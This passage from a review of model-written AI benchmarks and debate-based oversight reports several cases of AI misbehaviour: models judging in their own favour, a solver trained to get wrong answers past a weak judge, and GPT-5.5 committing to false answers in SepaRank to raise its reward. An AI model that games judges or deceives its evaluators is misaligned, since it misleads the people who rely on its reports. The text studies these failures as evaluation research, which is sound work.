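Failing to catch a few vague questions does limited damage if the verdicts on them are random, because random verdicts shrink the better model's lead without reversing it. Vague questions do more harm if the model that wrote them also answers them, because it will probably interpret its own wording the same way each time. If that model is also a judge, it may mark down rivals that interpret the question differently.

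A question's appearance can also be a misleading guide to its difficulty. In MathDuels, GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem that required advanced mathematical tools, and 17 models solved it. Only 11 solved another of GPT-5.2's problems, which took two sentences and was about colouring the corners of a 12-sided figure. Xu and colleagues point out that the difficulty is obvious in the first problem but hidden in the second. This is a reason to doubt filters like AutoBench's, in which the contestants rate each question before anyone answers it.

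### Do models write questions that suit them?

Gould and colleagues report that models can write questions that favour themselves. They kept only the questions that the model that wrote them answered correctly more than 55% of the time, which left none from Haiku 3.5. Four models did best on their own questions, and Sonnet 3.5 came close.

The filter could produce this result by itself. Suppose two equally good models can each answer a random half of 100 questions. Keeping only the 50 that the model that wrote the questions can answer gives that model a score of 100% and the other about 50%, even if the questions weren't written to favor either one. So the experiment doesn't show that models can tailor questions to their own strengths. But a contestant could apply the same filter before submitting its questions, which would give it an advantage in a contest that counts its own answers to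 them.

Comparing models' questions with questions written by people gives better evidence. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, including the answers. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, both on the model's own test and on a human-written one. The ratio was higher on the model's own test by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. So a model that was average on the human-written mathematics test would typically score about 10% above average on its own.

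Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible causes separately:

| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The author's answer key repeats its own mistakes | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The author chooses topics it is good at | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The author understands its own style of writing better | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three figures add up to more than the total because their effects overlap. Wrong answers in the key account for most of the advantage. An open-ended contest without reference answers removes this effect, unless the author also judges and accepts answers that repeat its mistakes. The effects of topic and style would remain, but they are small, as was the average home advantage in Agents-as-Peers.

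The advantage can be larger in subjects where the model writing the questions is weak. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages with relatively little training material, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated the texts into English. When separate scoring software compared the translations, each model's rank among the three was about 0.1 to 0.2 places higher on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantage rose to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and each model ranked itself first.

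This is probably because models rely on a few patterns of their own when they write in a language they are weak in. For example, more than a fifth of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, and Gemini handled these texts better than its rivals did.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues repeated the test with open-ended requests like those on Chatbot Arena, again using the model that wrote the requests as the judge. They describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean and much larger in Bemba and Aymara. That description fits Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about 0.2 places in English, Korean and Bemba. Using a familiar language therefore does not reliably remove the bias, although this experiment cannot separate the effect of writing the questions from that of judging the answers.

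### Can weaker models test stronger ones?

Questions from weak models may be too easy to separate the strongest models. Gould and colleagues tested this by having the four models other than Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 write all the questions. These questions clearly separated the two Sonnets, and the ranking barely changed when the Sonnets also wrote questions.

This was a fairly easy test, because Sonnet 4 was about 5 points ahead of Sonnet 3.5 in the full game. Two of the question writers were also within 2 points of Sonnet 3.5, so they were not much weaker.

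MathDuels suggests that strong question writers matter more when the top models are close in ability. Xu and colleagues tested problems on the three models that had been the best solvers before Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 arrived. At least one of the three failed on 27.6% of the problems written by the two newer models, compared with 8.0% of the problems written by the others. Weaker models can still write some questions that challenge stronger ones, but a contest would need many more of their questions.

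### How copies shift an average

Suppose a contest has 100 legal questions and 100 writing questions. Model A beats model B on 70% of the legal questions, and B beats A on 70% of the writing questions. Each model wins half of the comparisons overall, so they tie.

Now add three copies of every legal question, and suppose that each copy gives the same result as the original. There are 400 legal questions and still 100 writing questions, so A wins

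$$\frac{400 \times 0.7 + 100 \times 0.3}{500} = 62\%$$

of the comparisons. This is an Elo lead of 85 points, although neither model has changed. The usual 95% confidence interval for A's win rate would run from about 58% to 66%, because it treats the copies as new evidence.

Contestants can write duplicate questions without meaning to, as the many repeated questions in Agents-as-Peers show. Questions can also duplicate each other without sharing any wording. For example, a question asking for a memo on rent control and one asking for a memo on bus fares may test much the same skill.

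Adding a contestant nearly identical to one already in the contest can also distort ratings. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo can be susceptible to such clones.

### Letting an equilibrium weight the questions

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use game theory to decide how much each question counts. They imagine a game with three players:

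| Player | Chooses | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt player | A question | The size of u, whichever model wins |
| King | A model | u |
| Rebel | A model | −u, or −1 if it chooses the same model as the king |

The number u runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly a judge prefers the king's model's answer to the rebel's. The prompt player therefore does best with questions that separate the two models. The penalty for choosing the same model as the king gives the rebel a reason to choose another.

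The players are part of a calculation, and no language model acts as one. Each player assigns a probability to every option it could choose. The probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if no player could raise its expected payoff by changing its own while the others keep theirs. The rating of model m is then

$$r_m = \sum_q \sum_{m'} y_q \, z_{m'} \, u(q, m, m') - V$$

where y_q is the probability of question q, z_m′ is the probability that the rebel chooses model m′, and V is the king's expected payoff at the equilibrium. The rating is how much the king would gain or lose by always choosing m. The best models have a rating of 0, and the others have negative ratings. An ordinary average uses the same kind of sum but gives every question and every opponent equal weight.

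Copies of a question don't give the prompt player new options. If a legal question and a writing question each have a probability of 1/2 and three copies of the legal question are added, the four versions can split its half equally, with 1/8 each. The total weight on legal questions is still 1/2, so A and B still tie.

This works only if the method picks the same equilibrium before and after the copying, and a game can have many equilibria. A common way to choose one is to start with equal probabilities for all options and adjust them gradually. But this would give the four legal questions 4/5 of the weight at the start, which could lead to a different equilibrium. Liu, Gemp and colleagues instead start with probabilities that treat questions as one if they give the same results for every pair of models. Because the method compares results, it can also group differently worded questions that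 separate the models in exactly the same way.

### What the equilibrium ratings did

Liu, Gemp and colleagues tested the method on 17 models, using 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a set chosen to separate strong models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers. Before they added any copies, the method's ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places higher or lower.

The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. By 250 copies, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. Its first place is weak evidence of its quality, since it was also the judge, but the experiment does show that the copies did not affect its equilibrium rank.

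Real repeats are rarely exact copies. A model may answer the same question differently the second time, and the judge may change its verdict. Liu, Gemp and colleagues randomly shifted the copies' payoffs by up to 0.01, and the rankings changed only slightly with 1,000 copies. A reworded question could easily change a payoff by much more than that. The method's guarantee therefore doesn't cover most of the repeats in a contest like Agents-as-Peers.

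They also simulated what happens if developers build models to top the ranking. With Elo ratings, successive models specialised in whichever skill the first prompts tested most. Adding the prompts that best separated the existing models made this worse, because those prompts kept testing the same skill. Equilibrium ratings kept both models and prompts more varied. Real developers have goals besides ranking first, but the simulation shows that keeping only the questions that separate models well can encourage models to specialise too narrowly.

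### The price of an equilibrium

The method needs a verdict on every pair of models for every prompt. Liu, Gemp and colleagues compared 17 models, which form 136 pairs, and collected eight verdicts per pair on each of 500 prompts, or 544,000 in total. An 18th model would require another 68,000. They say the calculation can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts on ordinary hardware, but that going further would be difficult.

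The ratings are also harder to interpret than a win rate. They depend largely on a small set of prompts that separate the leading models, and they change with the kind of equilibrium used. When Liu, Gemp and colleagues used a coarse correlated equilibrium, which allows the players to coordinate their choices, three models tied for first, whereas the Nash equilibrium put them in a definite order. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a related method based on coarse correlated equilibria. Its ratings are also unaffected by copies, and it does not require selecting one equilibrium.

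A more serious problem for contests between question writers is that a single question can carry a lot of weight, whereas one bad question counts for only 0.2% in an average over 500. On five of the 500 prompts, one model beat all the others so decisively that the prompt and that model formed an equilibrium by themselves. One of these prompts asked for a small Python function to collect links, and Gemini 1.5 Flash won. The selection procedure chose a different equilibrium that spreads the weight over more prompts, but the prompt player still favors large differences between models, whether they come from ability, vagueness or a question that suits its author.

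Equilibrium ratings therefore seem more useful as a check than as the main result. If a model's position changes a lot between the two methods, a tester can look at which questions caused the change.

### Simpler remedies

Equal quotas limit how much any one author can shape the contest. After revising individual questions, Yuan and colleagues found that pooling tests from several authors reduced the average self-advantage to 0.031 with three authors and 0.008 with seven. But a quota on the total can still leave the subjects unbalanced. Each model in Agents-as-Peers wrote 35 questions, but some wrote as few as five in a category. MathDuels avoids this by spreading each author's 30 problems evenly over six areas.

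Equal quotas also limit how many problems the best authors contribute. The two newcomers in MathDuels wrote only about a tenth of the problems, although theirs were the most useful for testing the previous leaders. Larger quotas for strong authors would distinguish the leaders better but give those authors' favourite topics more weight.

Removing duplicates completely fixes the example with models A and B, as does keeping all the copies and giving each a quarter of the weight, but duplicates are hard to find. SKATE's software converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its content, and rejects a question only if its numbers are too close to those of an earlier question by the same model. It would not have stopped six models from each asking the same puzzle about widgets. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that the filter doesn't guarantee variety, and that all the models might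 share a weakness that none of them asks about.

Filtering for variety can also reduce self-advantage. When Xu, Agrawal and colleagues used the most varied quarter of each model's texts instead of a random quarter, the self-advantage fell from 0.21 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.24 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and Claude's small advantage disappeared.

The most direct remedy for self-favouring is to not let models answer their own questions, as MathDuels does. This gives an advantage to the model that writes the hardest questions, because it never has to answer them. Suppose three equally able models write questions for each other, and solvers get 90% of the first two models' questions right but only 60% of the third's. The third model answers only the easier questions and scores 90%, while the other two score 75%. With 19 models, only one of which wrote the harder questions, that model's lead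 would be less than 2 percentage points.

The Rasch formula largely corrects for this by estimating how hard each question is. In a contest decided by pairwise comparisons, a tester can instead compare two models only on questions that neither of them wrote. If 12 models write 35 questions each, every pair can still be compared on 350 of the 420 questions.

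## Counting an answer as correct if it survives criticism

In February 2026, Marro and colleagues proposed a method they call critique-resilient benchmarking. A critic model claims that an answer contains one specific error, and a judge decides only whether that error is real, which is a narrower task than assessing the whole answer. An answer counts as correct if no critic can show such an error.

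### Confirming one error

To show an error in an answer, a critic needs evidence, such as a counterexample, that a judge can verify from a short excerpt. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) defines a counterexample as an input that satisfies a claim's conditions but not its conclusion.

Suppose a solver offers this proof that infinitely many primes have the form 2ⁿ − 1:

1. If n is composite, then 2ⁿ − 1 is composite.
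2. So if n is prime, then 2ⁿ − 1 is prime.
3. There are infinitely many primes n.
4. So infinitely many primes have the form 2ⁿ − 1.

A critic objects to step 2 and gives n = 11 as a witness, since 11 is prime but 2¹¹ − 1 is 2,047, which equals 23 × 89. A judge can confirm this with one multiplication, without knowing how to prove steps 1 and 3. The witness refutes the proof, but the conclusion could still be true.

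A judge has to check every step of a proof before accepting it. A judge who assesses each step with 99% accuracy would check a 200-step proof without a mistake only about 13% of the time, if the mistakes are independent.

Only the judge's work gets easier, though. The models still have to find the error, which may require understanding the whole proof. An answer that survives may therefore contain an error that these critics missed. Marro and colleagues see this dependence on the critics as an advantage, because a tester can rerun an old set of questions with stronger critics.

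### How a round works

1. The proposer writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model looks for an error in that answer or a flaw in the question. A single confirmed objection removes the question.
3. The solver answers the question or gives up, which loses it the round.
4. The proposer accepts the solver's answer, and the solver wins, or it objects to something specific.
5. The two models debate the objection for up to five turns each, and either can concede early.
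6. All the other models vote on the objection. A unanimous verdict stands, and people decide the rest.

The proposer wins the round if the objection is upheld, and the solver wins if it isn't. If people can't decide, the round doesn't count.

Step 2 partly replaces an answer key by removing vague questions and those whose proposer committed to a false answer. It doesn't stop trapdoors, because the proposer answers those questions correctly.

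A critic can also object that an answer is obscure, meaning it leaves out so much that a judge can't check it with reasonable effort. Without this rule, an answer could survive because no critic could follow it.

### Rating solvers, proposers and questions

The chance that solver b wins on question i from proposer a is

$$P = \sigma(\beta_b - \alpha_a - \delta_{a,i})$$

where β_b is the solver's strength, α_a is the proposer's strength, and δ_{a,i} is how much harder this question is than the proposer's usual ones. This is the Rasch formula with a question's difficulty split into two parts. If β is 2 and α is 1, the solver wins 73% of the time on a typical question from that proposer and 50% on one that is harder by 1.

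The proposer's strength combines two skills, writing hard questions and finding errors in the answers. Marro and colleagues considered rating these skills separately, but the results of single rounds don't allow it, because a solver's win looks the same whether the question was easy or the proposer missed an error. So a model that writes hard questions but misses errors in the answers will look like a model that writes easy questions.

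### Eight models and 352 questions

Marro and colleagues tested the method on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, with up to five attempts at a valid one. Of the 352 questions, 271 passed step 2. The four strongest models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale) succeeded in all 44 areas, while Phi-4 succeeded in 15 and GPT-3.5 in eight.

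Seven solvers for each of the 271 questions gave 1,897 rounds:

| What happened | Rounds |
|---|---|
| The solver gave up | 78 |
| The proposer accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The judges all upheld the objection | 566 |
| The judges all rejected the objection | 10 |
| The judges did not agree, and people decided | 44 |

(The published counts add up to two more than the total.)

The human judges had advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. They spent about 90 hours on the work and ruled on 186 objections, including some from preliminary experiments and earlier attempts at valid questions. If the 90 hours cover all 186, each ruling took about half an hour.

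The ratings correctly predicted 92% of results on questions not used to calculate them, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result. The solver ratings also had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics contests (AIME, BRUMO and HMMT).

These correlations are high partly because the models fall into two widely separated groups. The four strongest models scored above 80% on every contest, and the other four scored below 30%. A ranking that put the strong four above the weak four and ordered each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment shows that the method can distinguish GPT-5.2 from GPT-4o, but it gives little evidence that the method can order the leading models.

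### Can weak models judge strong ones?

Marro and colleagues also used each of the eight models as the judge in place of people. The resulting solver rankings correlated with the originals at 0.98 to 1, even when the judge was GPT-3.5. Marro and colleagues conclude informally on their project page that if GPT-3.5 can judge a contest that includes GPT-5.2, mathematicians should be able to judge the next generation of models.

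The rankings had little room to change, however. In two-thirds of the rounds, the solver gave up or the proposer accepted the answer, so no judge was involved. Most of the remaining verdicts were unanimous, so the weak models on the panel had already agreed with the strong ones. A judge that upheld every objection would have matched 98% of those verdicts.

The debate also made some verdicts easy, because judges had instructions to treat a solver's concession as proof that the objection was right. In one round, a solver admitted that it had called a Hilbert–Schmidt norm the trace norm. Five judges upheld the objection, but GPT-3.5 voted for the solver, although it wrote in its explanation that the objection was valid.

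### What other debate experiments found

Researchers have studied a similar arrangement as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In it, two strong models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks one. The researchers hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, even when the judge couldn't have found the truth alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and several models as judges. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, arguing about unfamiliar scientific topics such as mirror life. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing only one side did not help. But with only two answers to choose from, guessing would score 50% on average, and the percentages are consistent with a group of 92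 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Accuracy started below 50% partly because the researchers aimed for about half the judges to begin with a false belief. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

Debate may help only when the critic knows something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings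 are too few to establish a general rule.

Elasky and colleagues also found that one criticism gave nearly all the benefit and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The five-turn debates in Marro and colleagues' contest may add little beyond the original objection, except by giving solvers a chance to concede. A less adversarial exchange might help weak judges more. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when the two sides worked through their disagreement step by step than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

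A critic can also learn to win with bad objections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong answers past the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. But in early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words.

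The proposers in Marro and colleagues' contest were not trained to win objections. If developers began training models for such a contest, the judges might uphold more false objections.

### Errors that critics miss

The proposer accepted 1,201 of the 1,819 answers that solvers gave, and nobody else examined those answers during the contest. The method therefore depends heavily on how often a single critic overlooks an error.

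To check this, Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any in the contest. It agreed with between 88% and 96% of the critiques, depending on which model wrote them. It agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's critiques, even though it judged that GPT-3.5 had answered only 16% of questions correctly. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. If the figure for GPT-3.5 covers only answers to its own eight valid questions, it is based on at most 56 verdicts. Those questions were probably easy, and a critic that accepted every answer would also have done well on them. F1 scores normally take missed errors into account, but the published ones can be calculated from the agreement rates, to within rounding, so they give no further information about missed errors. And GPT-5.4 would miss any error that it shared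 with the other models.

Marro and colleagues also looked for surviving answers that contradicted each other, since at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 4.2% of 3,779 pairs. The rate between the four strongest models was at most 0.4%, but GPT-3.5's surviving answers contradicted each of those models' surviving answers about one time in seven. So perhaps a seventh of GPT-3.5's surviving answers were wrong. The low rate among the strongest models is encouraging, but it could also mean that they make the same mistakes.

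Critics look much less reliable when their judgments are compared with those of experts. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models check 888 proofs that experts had already marked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model at finding faults, rejected invalid proofs for the right reason only 56% of the time. GPT-5.5 managed 55% and Claude Opus 4.8 35%. The test left out proofs that were easy to judge, so critics would probably do better on ordinary answers.

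The kind of error that critics missed is a bigger concern. About 88% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted had faulty reasoning or an incomplete structure. Kong and colleagues suggest that models struggle when finding the flaw requires looking at the whole argument. A judge may need only a short excerpt to confirm such a flaw, but only after a critic has found it.

Checking an answer more times catches more errors. Kong and colleagues trained a separate model to check proofs. When they rejected a proof if any one of eight checks found a fault, the share of invalid proofs they caught rose from 77% to 85%, while the share of valid proofs they accepted fell only from 81% to 79%. In Marro and colleagues' method, every model criticises the proposer's answer, but only the proposer criticises the solver's. Letting every model criticise both would probably catch more errors, but it would take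 more computation.

A critic can sometimes know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a solver claims that a 600-digit number is prime because it has no factor in any of a thousand ranges. A standard test can quickly show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of those ranges must contain a factor, but there may be no practical way to find out which. The critic can still refute the conclusion by citing the test result. For other arguments there may be no such test, and then the wrong answer survives.

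### Answers with nothing to refute

Even in mathematics, a valid counterexample can refute the wording of a conjecture without refuting the intended claim. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests models on randomly chosen conjectures, reports some counterexamples so simple that they probably did only that. One was the trivial group, which has a single element. Marro and colleagues let judges reject an objection as minor, but deciding what is minor requires some of the broader judgement that the method was supposed to avoid.

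In matters of taste, critics can rarely give checkable evidence that an answer is wrong. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) collects critiques of photographs from an online forum, where competent critics of the same picture routinely disagree. If a critic objects that a photograph is too dark, a judge can agree but can't confirm that the darkness is an error. Upholding such objections would turn the contest back into a vote on preferences, with the judges' usual biases.

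If judges upheld only criticisms that identify provable errors, the ratings for open-ended work would measure little except carefulness. Suppose 2% of model A's policy memos contain a provable error, such as a misread statute, and 4% of model B's do. Each model would have to write about 560 memos for the expected difference in error rates to reach 1.96 standard errors. Even then, A's higher rating would show only that it makes fewer such errors, and B might still give better advice.

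## Scoring by disagreement, without a judge

In *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose SepaRank, a contest that needs neither an answer key nor judges. A model that proposes a question earns points when the models solving it disagree, and a solver does well when it predicts the answer the proposer committed to. This avoids the problem of judges that favour their own work or repeat each other's mistakes.

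### How a round works

1. The proposer writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no.
2. Five solvers see the question but not the committed answer. Each reports a probability that the committed answer is yes.
3. The proposer earns four times the variance of the reports.
4. Each solver loses the squared distance between its report and the committed answer.

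If m solvers report p₁ to p_m, with an average of p̄, and the committed answer is y, then

$$\text{reward} = \frac{4}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i - \bar{p})^2, \qquad \text{loss}_i = (p_i - y)^2$$

The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is never more than 1/4, so the reward is never more than 1.

Suppose the solvers report 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.58, the average squared distance from it is 0.126, and the proposer earns about 0.50. The solvers' losses depend on the committed answer:

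| Report | Loss if the committed answer is yes | Loss if it is no |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The proposer earns 0.50 in both cases because its reward formula does not include the committed answer. It would earn nothing if all five reports were 0.5 or all five were 0.9.

To combine the two roles, SepaRank calculates how many standard deviations each model's reward and average loss lie from the average for all models in that round. It averages the two figures, counting a lower loss as better, and adds up the results over the whole game to get the model's rating.

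### Why a solver should report what it believes

The squared loss is known as the Brier score, and it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief. If a solver believes that the committed answer is yes with probability q and reports p, its expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The solver can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A solver that is 70% sure has an expected loss of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, but 0.30 if it reports 1. Reporting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 whatever the answer is.

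The rule guarantees honest reports only from forecasters who want the best score on average, as Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of ways to reward honest answers. A model optimizing only for first place might gamble on extreme reports when it is behind.

A solver in SepaRank can also lower a rival proposer's reward by misreporting its belief. In the example above, a solver that believes 0.9 but reports 0.8 adds 0.01 to its own expected loss and reduces the proposer's reward by about 0.045. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the rewards and losses compare after scaling.

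### What happens to "What number am I thinking of?"

The guessing game becomes a yes-or-no question if the proposer asks, "Am I thinking of an odd number?" No solver has any information about this, so each should report 0.5. The variance is then zero, and the proposer earns nothing. The same is true when the odds are uneven. If the question is whether a secret number from 1 to 10 is 7, every solver should report 0.1, and the variance is again zero.

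Trapdoors fail for the same reason. Suppose a proposer multiplies two very large primes and asks whether the smaller one ends in 3. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so solvers that cannot factorise the product should all report 0.25.

This defence works only if solvers are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Han and colleagues assume that calibration does not get worse as models become more capable, so that sufficiently capable solvers all report the same probability when none of them has useful information.

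Weaker models can break the defence. In Han and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini favoured the wrong answer 40% of the time while remaining confident. Its average loss was 0.388, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always reporting 0.5. If one solver reports 1 on a question about a secret number and the other four report 0.5, the proposer scores 0.16. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged only 0.086 for the programs it wrote as proposer, according to *measuring intelligence beyond human*, a summary of the paper. So an empty question can score higher than a genuine one if one of the five solvers is overconfident.

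The defence also has a drawback. If the strongest model writes a sound question that no other model can answer, the others may all report 0.5, or all be confidently wrong in the same way. Their reports agree in either case, so the proposer gets no credit, whereas the same question would win the round in The Token Games. A model far ahead of the others can still show its lead in SepaRank by predicting their answers well.

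### Aiming at the leaders

The easiest way for a proposer to earn a high reward is to set a question that strong models can answer and weak ones can't. If three solvers report 1 and two report 0, the proposer earns 0.96. If only one of the five is right and the others are confidently wrong, it earns 0.64. Proposers may therefore keep separating the stronger half of the models from the weaker half, which adds little information about how the top models rank.

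To counter this, SepaRank chooses stronger models as solvers more often. All models start with an equal chance of being chosen. Every five rounds, SepaRank updates these chances by multiplying each model's weight by a factor that depends on its results so far. A small fixed share of the probability is always split evenly among the models, so none drops out.

The adjustment probably had little effect in the experiment. In a 20-round game, only three updates could influence later rounds. Each question also went to five of the ten other models, so even a perfect choice of solvers would have included some outside the top few.

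A proposer can also increase its reward by joining many questions into one. Suppose two solvers each give a simple true statement a 99% probability and two others each give it 90%. The proposer would earn less than 0.01 by asking about that statement alone. If it asks whether 20 independent statements of this kind are all true, the first two solvers should report about 0.82 and the others about 0.12, and the reward rises to 0.48. Han and colleagues point out that this may be a fair way to make a question harder, since the solver has more to work out. They did not see any model do it.

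### Eleven models and two versions

Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five developers. In the program version, the proposer writes a Python program that returns 0 or 1 and commits to one of the two as the answer. A computer runs the program twice to check that it gives the same result. In the plain-language version, the proposer writes a question of up to 2,000 characters, and nothing checks the committed answer.

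Each version had ten games of 20 rounds, and every model proposed one question per round. If every proposal was usable, each version produced 2,200 questions and 11,000 reports. The models had no tools and used their lowest reasoning settings to save money. Han and colleagues suspect that the low reasoning settings are why Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did badly, since both improved in a later test with more reasoning.

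*measuring intelligence beyond human* gives these totals for the program version, with 95% margins of error:

| Model | Total score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.9 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 3.3 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini (last) | −6.9 ± 2.2 |

The same two models led the plain-language version, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76, compared with 0.008 for the programs). Many other neighbours in that ranking were also too close to separate. The two versions' rankings correlated at 0.93, which for 11 models is equivalent to seven or eight swaps between neighbours.

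This agreement is encouraging because the plain-language version had no program to settle disagreements. However, the same models played both versions under the same scoring rules, so the rankings would also agree if both versions mostly measured skill at this particular game.

SepaRank's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the models' average score on a set of other tests. For individual tests, the correlation ranged from 0.95 for Winogrande, which tests common-sense reasoning, to 0.61 for GSM-Symbolic, which tests school mathematics. With 11 models, the approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.78 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.94 and 0.02 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.61.

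Han and colleagues also extracted a single common factor from the other tests, much as the psychologist Charles Spearman derived "general intelligence" from people's exam results. The version of SepaRank with more reasoning correlated 0.95 with this factor, but so did MMLU-Pro, an ordinary multiple-choice test. SepaRank is therefore about as good as MMLU-Pro at ranking a group that runs from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5. Han and colleagues designed SepaRank for when such tests stop separating the best models, and this result doesn't show whether it would still work then.

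### Predicting the proposer instead of the truth

A solver's loss depends on the answer the proposer committed to, even if that answer is false. One of GPT-5.5's programs used the value NaN ("not a number"), which Python does not treat as equal to itself. But if x is NaN, the list [x] does equal itself, because Python first checks whether the two lists contain the same object. A program that compares the lists therefore returns 1, although a solver that applies only the first rule would predict 0.

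GPT-5.5 committed to 1 in one game and to 0 in another. Suppose one solver accounts for both of the program's rules and reports 0.95, while a second accounts for only the first rule and reports 0.1. If the committed answer is 1, the first solver loses 0.0025 and the second loses 0.81. If it is 0, the first loses 0.90 and the second loses 0.01, so the second solver scores much better despite misunderstanding the program. GPT-5.5 gets the same reward whichever answer it commits to.

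In the program version, about 87% of committed answers matched what the program returned. Proposals with false commitments earned 2.4 times as much as honest ones. GPT-5.5, which finished first, committed to false answers most often, 41% of the time.

The figure of 2.4 does not show how much a lie earns. Solvers report before they learn the committed answer, so a false commitment cannot change their reports on that question. At least three other things could produce the difference:

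- Lying can affect later questions. All the models see the results of past rounds, so some solvers may start to expect a trick while others continue to trust the program. Han and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind.
- Some false commitments may be mistakes. A program that is hard to follow can split the solvers and also mislead the model that wrote it.
- GPT-5.5 may account for much of the difference. If all the models wrote equally many programs, it made about 29% of the false commitments, and its programs may have earned high rewards for other reasons.

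GPT-5.5's false answers were probably not all mistakes, though, because it alternated between true and false commitments on the same type of program.

Against well-calibrated solvers, this strategy should fail. Suppose a proposer lies at random a fraction r of the time, and a solver gives a probability of a that the true answer is yes. The solver should then report

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)r = r + (1-2r)a$$

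All differences between solvers are multiplied by 1 − 2r, so the proposer's reward is multiplied by (1 − 2r)². With r at 0.41, the reward would fall by 97%.

Solvers in the main games could not make this correction because they apparently did not see who had written the current question. At best they could allow for the average rate of lying, about 13%. That would cut every proposer's reward by 45%, so one model's lies would also reduce the rewards of honest models.

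In the later test with more reasoning, solvers could see who had proposed each question. One proposer had asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to no. Qwen 3.7-Max treated this proposer's commitments as unpredictable and reported 0.5, which limited its loss to 0.25. If every solver did this, the proposer would earn nothing.

The solvers' scores also suggest that predicting lies matters. Claude Opus 4.8 faced false commitments in about 14% of other models' programs. If it had understood every program perfectly but couldn't tell which commitments were false, its best possible average loss would have been about 0.12. Its actual loss was 0.095, the third-lowest, so it was probably predicting some of the lies. Because models never answer their own questions, GPT-5.5 faced fewer false commitments than its rivals, at about 10%.

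Opus 4.8 finished only fifth overall, mainly because its own programs were too easy to understand. About 92% of them had explanatory comments, 70% described the calculation step by step, and 97.5% of its commitments were honest. These qualities are good in a programming assistant but lowered its score here.

Han and colleagues argue that separating other models requires understanding their abilities and intentions, and that this is part of intelligence. That defence is reasonable if the rating is meant to measure strategic skill, but less convincing for someone choosing a model to review a contract. For programs, a tester could remove most of the problem by marking solvers against what the program returns, but a plain-language question has no such output, so solvers can only be marked against the models' own answers.

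### What the models asked in plain language

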